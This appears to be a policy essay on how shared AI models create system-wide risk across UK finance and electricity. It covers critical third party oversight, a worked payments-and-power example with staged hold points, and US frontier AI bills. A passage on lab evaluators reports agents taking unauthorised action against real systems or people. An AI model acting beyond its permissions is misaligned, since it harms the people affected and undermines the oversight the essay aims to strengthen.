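In June 2026 American authorities told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreigners from other users, so it cut everyone off, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The authorities had lifted the restrictions by July, but the British government began to estimate what losing access to advanced American models would cost. Any firm that relied on those models alone for a vital service would have found out that month how long it took to switch to another.

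The FSB lists switching time among its indicators but found little sign that authorities study it in depth. In the British survey, only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier. Even a successful test can be misleading, because a firm usually runs it alone. If a supplier handling 60% of a country's AI work failed, a backup handling 20% would have to quadruple its output within hours to replace it. A bank that switched in two hours during its own test might wait days in such a failure.

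Returning to manual work has a similar problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that a fallback that exists on paper but has no staff is not a safeguard, and calls it "fictional" where a firm has closed its manual process or let its staff's skills fade. The only way to test a fallback is to switch the AI off for a while and watch what happens. Accidental outages also give some evidence. The FSB cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in share-trading volume and volatility, which suggests that some traders had come to depend on ChatGPT.

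Planned joint tests are rarer. The Bank of England's planned tests of AI-enabled cyberattacks may focus on attacks that disrupt many firms at once, according to the banking trade body UK Finance. These tests would produce the fifth measurement for finance, but they wouldn't show what happens to a bank when it and its power company lose the same AI model.

### The UK's rules for critical suppliers

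Britain has gone some way towards supervising the suppliers themselves, through its rules for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which companies qualify, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its arm for supervising banks and insurers) and the FCA oversee them jointly. According to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), the regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

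Oversight of the first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on July 13, 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms on November 17 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. In January, a committee of Parliament had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (background in Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee then criticised it for not committing to the deadline (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*,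 2026).

Shelby makes the fullest case for treating AI this way. Most AI rules concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, while rules on operational resilience concern whether a service continues when a system fails. A bank can meet the first and fail the second, for example by running a vital service on one excellent model that it cannot replace.

Shelby would have firms list every AI system behind each important service and sort the systems by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them. A system is "substitutable" if another model could take over, "degradable" if the service could run in a reduced form without AI, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. The most dangerous systems are both critical and irreducible. A bank's payment monitoring system falls into this group if the bank replaces its rule-based software with an AI model and then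 deletes the old software. Keeping the old software in working order would avoid this. This sorting is a good basis for hold points because it doesn't require an estimate of how often the model will fail.

The method works best inside one firm. Shelby acknowledges that a firm can't see which other firms depend on the same model, and that only an authority with a view of the whole sector can. The British regime provides that view only for finance. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. If a cloud company serves both banks and hospitals, the regulators can ask only about its services to the banks.

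### Payments and electricity: a worked example

Suppose a country's banks want AI agents to execute payments. So far, the agents only prepare payments for staff to approve. In the same year, the country's electricity firms want to use the same AI model to schedule power stations and batteries. The figures that follow are invented.

The banking regulator looks at a pilot in which agents made 3 million payments over 180 days without a serious error. By the rule of three, their serious error rate is probably below one in a million, compared with about one in 200,000 for staff. If the model fails, the banks can return to their old methods in 10 hours, and their customers can tolerate 24 hours of disruption. On this evidence, the regulator approves the use of the agents.

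The electricity regulator approves the model too. It finds that the model's schedules waste less fuel than the engineers', and that if the model fails, engineers can take over in four hours while reserve plants can cover the gap for six hours.

Both decisions are reasonable on the evidence, but a joint review would start by asking what the electricity firms need from the banks during a failure. Engineers who schedule by hand are cautious, so the firms have to buy extra fuel and power and pay for it the same day. Suppose their cash and credit last eight hours, and a fault in the shared model stops the banks' agents as well as their own. If payments resume after ten hours, some electricity firms can't pay their suppliers for two hours. The banks' 24-hour limit was based on what ordinary customers can bear, so neither regulator had a reason to look for the eight-hour limit. The remedy may be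 cheap, since fuel suppliers could agree in advance to give two days' credit in an emergency.

The review would also estimate the chance that both sectors lose their models on the same day. Suppose any model has a 2% chance each year of failing completely for one day. If the two sectors used different models that failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same day would be 0.02 × 0.02 ÷ 365, or about one in 900,000 a year. With a shared model, it would be one in 50. Separate models can still fail together, because they may run on the same cloud service or make the same mistakes (the risk floor), so separating them would reduce the risk by less than these numbers imply.

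The pilot provides almost no evidence on whether 2% is right. Total failures, like faults that strike Waymo's whole fleet, have to be counted by the day, so the 3 million payments amount to only 180 trials. The upper bound on their rate is 3 ÷ 180 a day, or about six a year. Because this evidence is so weak, the regulators would do better to judge how well the two sectors cope without the model, which they can test directly.

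The hold points could then look like this.

| Stage | Banks | Electricity firms | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents prepare payments and staff approve them | The model proposes schedules and engineers approve them | Both sectors name the model, version and cloud service they use |
| 2 | Agents execute up to 2% of payments, each below £1,000 | As in stage 1 | Banks take the work back within eight hours in an unannounced test |
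| 3 | As in stage 2 | The model schedules a tenth of generating capacity | Both sectors cope with losing the model on the same day in a joint exercise |
| 4 | Agents execute up to 20% of payments | The model schedules up to half of capacity | A second developer's model, already doing live work, takes over in both sectors at once |

Only one sector moves at stage 2 and only the other at stage 3, so the regulators know where to look if something goes wrong. The percentages are arbitrary, but a sensible ceiling for each stage is the amount of work that the firms have shown they can take back.

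The regulators would also need a way to catch what Shelby calls silent degradation, when a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, like the hospital's bad but normal-looking bed plans. The banks could mix in test payments with known correct answers every day and return the work to staff if the agents' score fell below a set level. The electricity firms could do the same with past days for which they already know the best schedule.

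Refusing to scale further is also much safer than switching everything off. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a warning from some members of its industry forum that a "kill switch" for a faulty system could block payments across the financial system. If agents execute 20% of payments and staff can take back another 5% of all payments each day, an immediate shutdown leaves 15% unprocessed on the first day, while a gradual return takes four days but leaves none unprocessed. The gradual return is probably better unless the agents are doing serious harm. The regulators should make that choice at stage 1, when there is time to consider it.

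### Who could do it?

**Sector regulators acting together** could carry out the review above. They know their industries and can already refuse approval. The joint oversight of critical third parties shows that three regulators can share one task, although all three deal with finance and are required by law to cooperate. Regulators would struggle to notice which sectors need a joint review, because nobody at the banking regulator is responsible for checking which model the power companies have just bought. America's 17 assessments showed that separate reports give little overall picture, even when one agency is supposed to combine them.

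A central body could keep a single list of models and suppliers under one set of definitions, as the British government's central register is meant to do for AI risks. It would know less than a sector regulator about how a control room works, and without legal powers it would depend on the information others chose to send.

Central banks have the most experience with system-wide tests and are used to handling confidential information. The FSB encourages financial authorities to share information with non-financial ones, which could give a central bank some of what it needs to know about other sectors. But its staff could only guess how long a hospital can work with paper records, and it would naturally weigh an outage by the harm to banks.

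Evaluators inside AI laboratories would see things that the others can't. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, over ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A bank's own pilot might never reveal that tendency. Evaluators could also learn of a coming update before any customer does. But they can't see from a laboratory whether electricity engineers still know how to schedule by hand, and few existing evaluation bodies have the power to act.

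They can also lose access. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A country that relies on foreign models can't count on testing them before its banks do.

The best arrangement is probably a small central body with a legal right to suppliers' data and the power to make a sector regulator wait. Sector regulators would collect the incident figures and test whether firms can return to manual work, because they already inspect the firms. The central body would match the supplier lists, choose which sectors should run exercises together and publish what it could. It would need no power to approve anything, so each firm would still deal with only one regulator.

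### What the American proposals would add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals by members of the US Congress on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

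Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That wait is a hold point, but it applies to developing AI, not to using it.

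These proposals would let a government see a model's dangerous abilities and stop its release or training. In the payments example, they would help if the model could break into bank systems or tended to act without permission. They would do much less about the two-hour gap in payments, because the model is safe enough to release and the danger comes from who uses it. The SAFE AI Act might address that problem indirectly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to find out what their customers use the models for.

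Those who evaluate models before release and those who assess their use therefore need each other's findings. An evaluator who knew that a model ran both payments and power stations would have good reason to test an update more strictly, and a bank regulator who knew the evaluator's findings could set a lower ceiling at stage 2.

### Cost, confidentiality, delay and capture

Collecting data costs regulators and firms money, and some of the data would go unread. But AI use is concentrated enough to limit the cost. In the British survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all systems and 62% of the most important ones. An authority could ask those ten for detailed information and everyone else for a single page. This would miss a thousand small clinics that all use one supplier, which is another reason to ask the suppliers.

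Confidentiality is a harder problem. Developers treat their customer lists as commercial secrets, and a map of which services rely on which models would raise the same security worry as the UK's risk register. Much of the assessment needs only totals, such as the share of payments that runs on each model. The FSB found that just over half of the supervisors that collect AI data already publish aggregate results. But joint exercises need the names, so at least one office would have to hold them. Keeping that list offline and limiting it to vital services would reduce the risk but not remove it.

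HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation of a critical third party to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, and a developer may replace its model in that time. Hold points should therefore attach to the use, such as executing payments, so that the process doesn't restart with every new version. If payment agents would save banks £1 million a day, a 90-day hold costs £90 million. If a failure of payments and electricity together would cost £20 billion and has a 2% chance each year, the expected loss is £400 million a year. The hold would pay for itself within a year if the exercise led to changes that cut that loss by a quarter. With a 0.2% chance, it would take about nine years, which is a fair argument for keeping most uses of AI free of hold points.

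Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's plan. The worry is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives, because a large developer can afford tests that would ruin a small one, and evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access. In the British survey, 81% of financial firms already relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to understand bought-in AI systems, and only 24% reported deep knowledge of those systems.

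Getting the decisive evidence from customers would weaken the developers' influence. A developer can argue about how to score a test of its model, but it has little control over whether a bank's staff took back the payments work within eight hours. Large banks might try to shape the rules instead, for example by asking for exercises that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Tying the hold points to a share of the country's payments would mostly prevent that, because a small bank would seldom reach one on its own. The regulator would still have to add up the shares of small banks that use the same model, or a hundred of them could reach a hold point together without any of them noticing.
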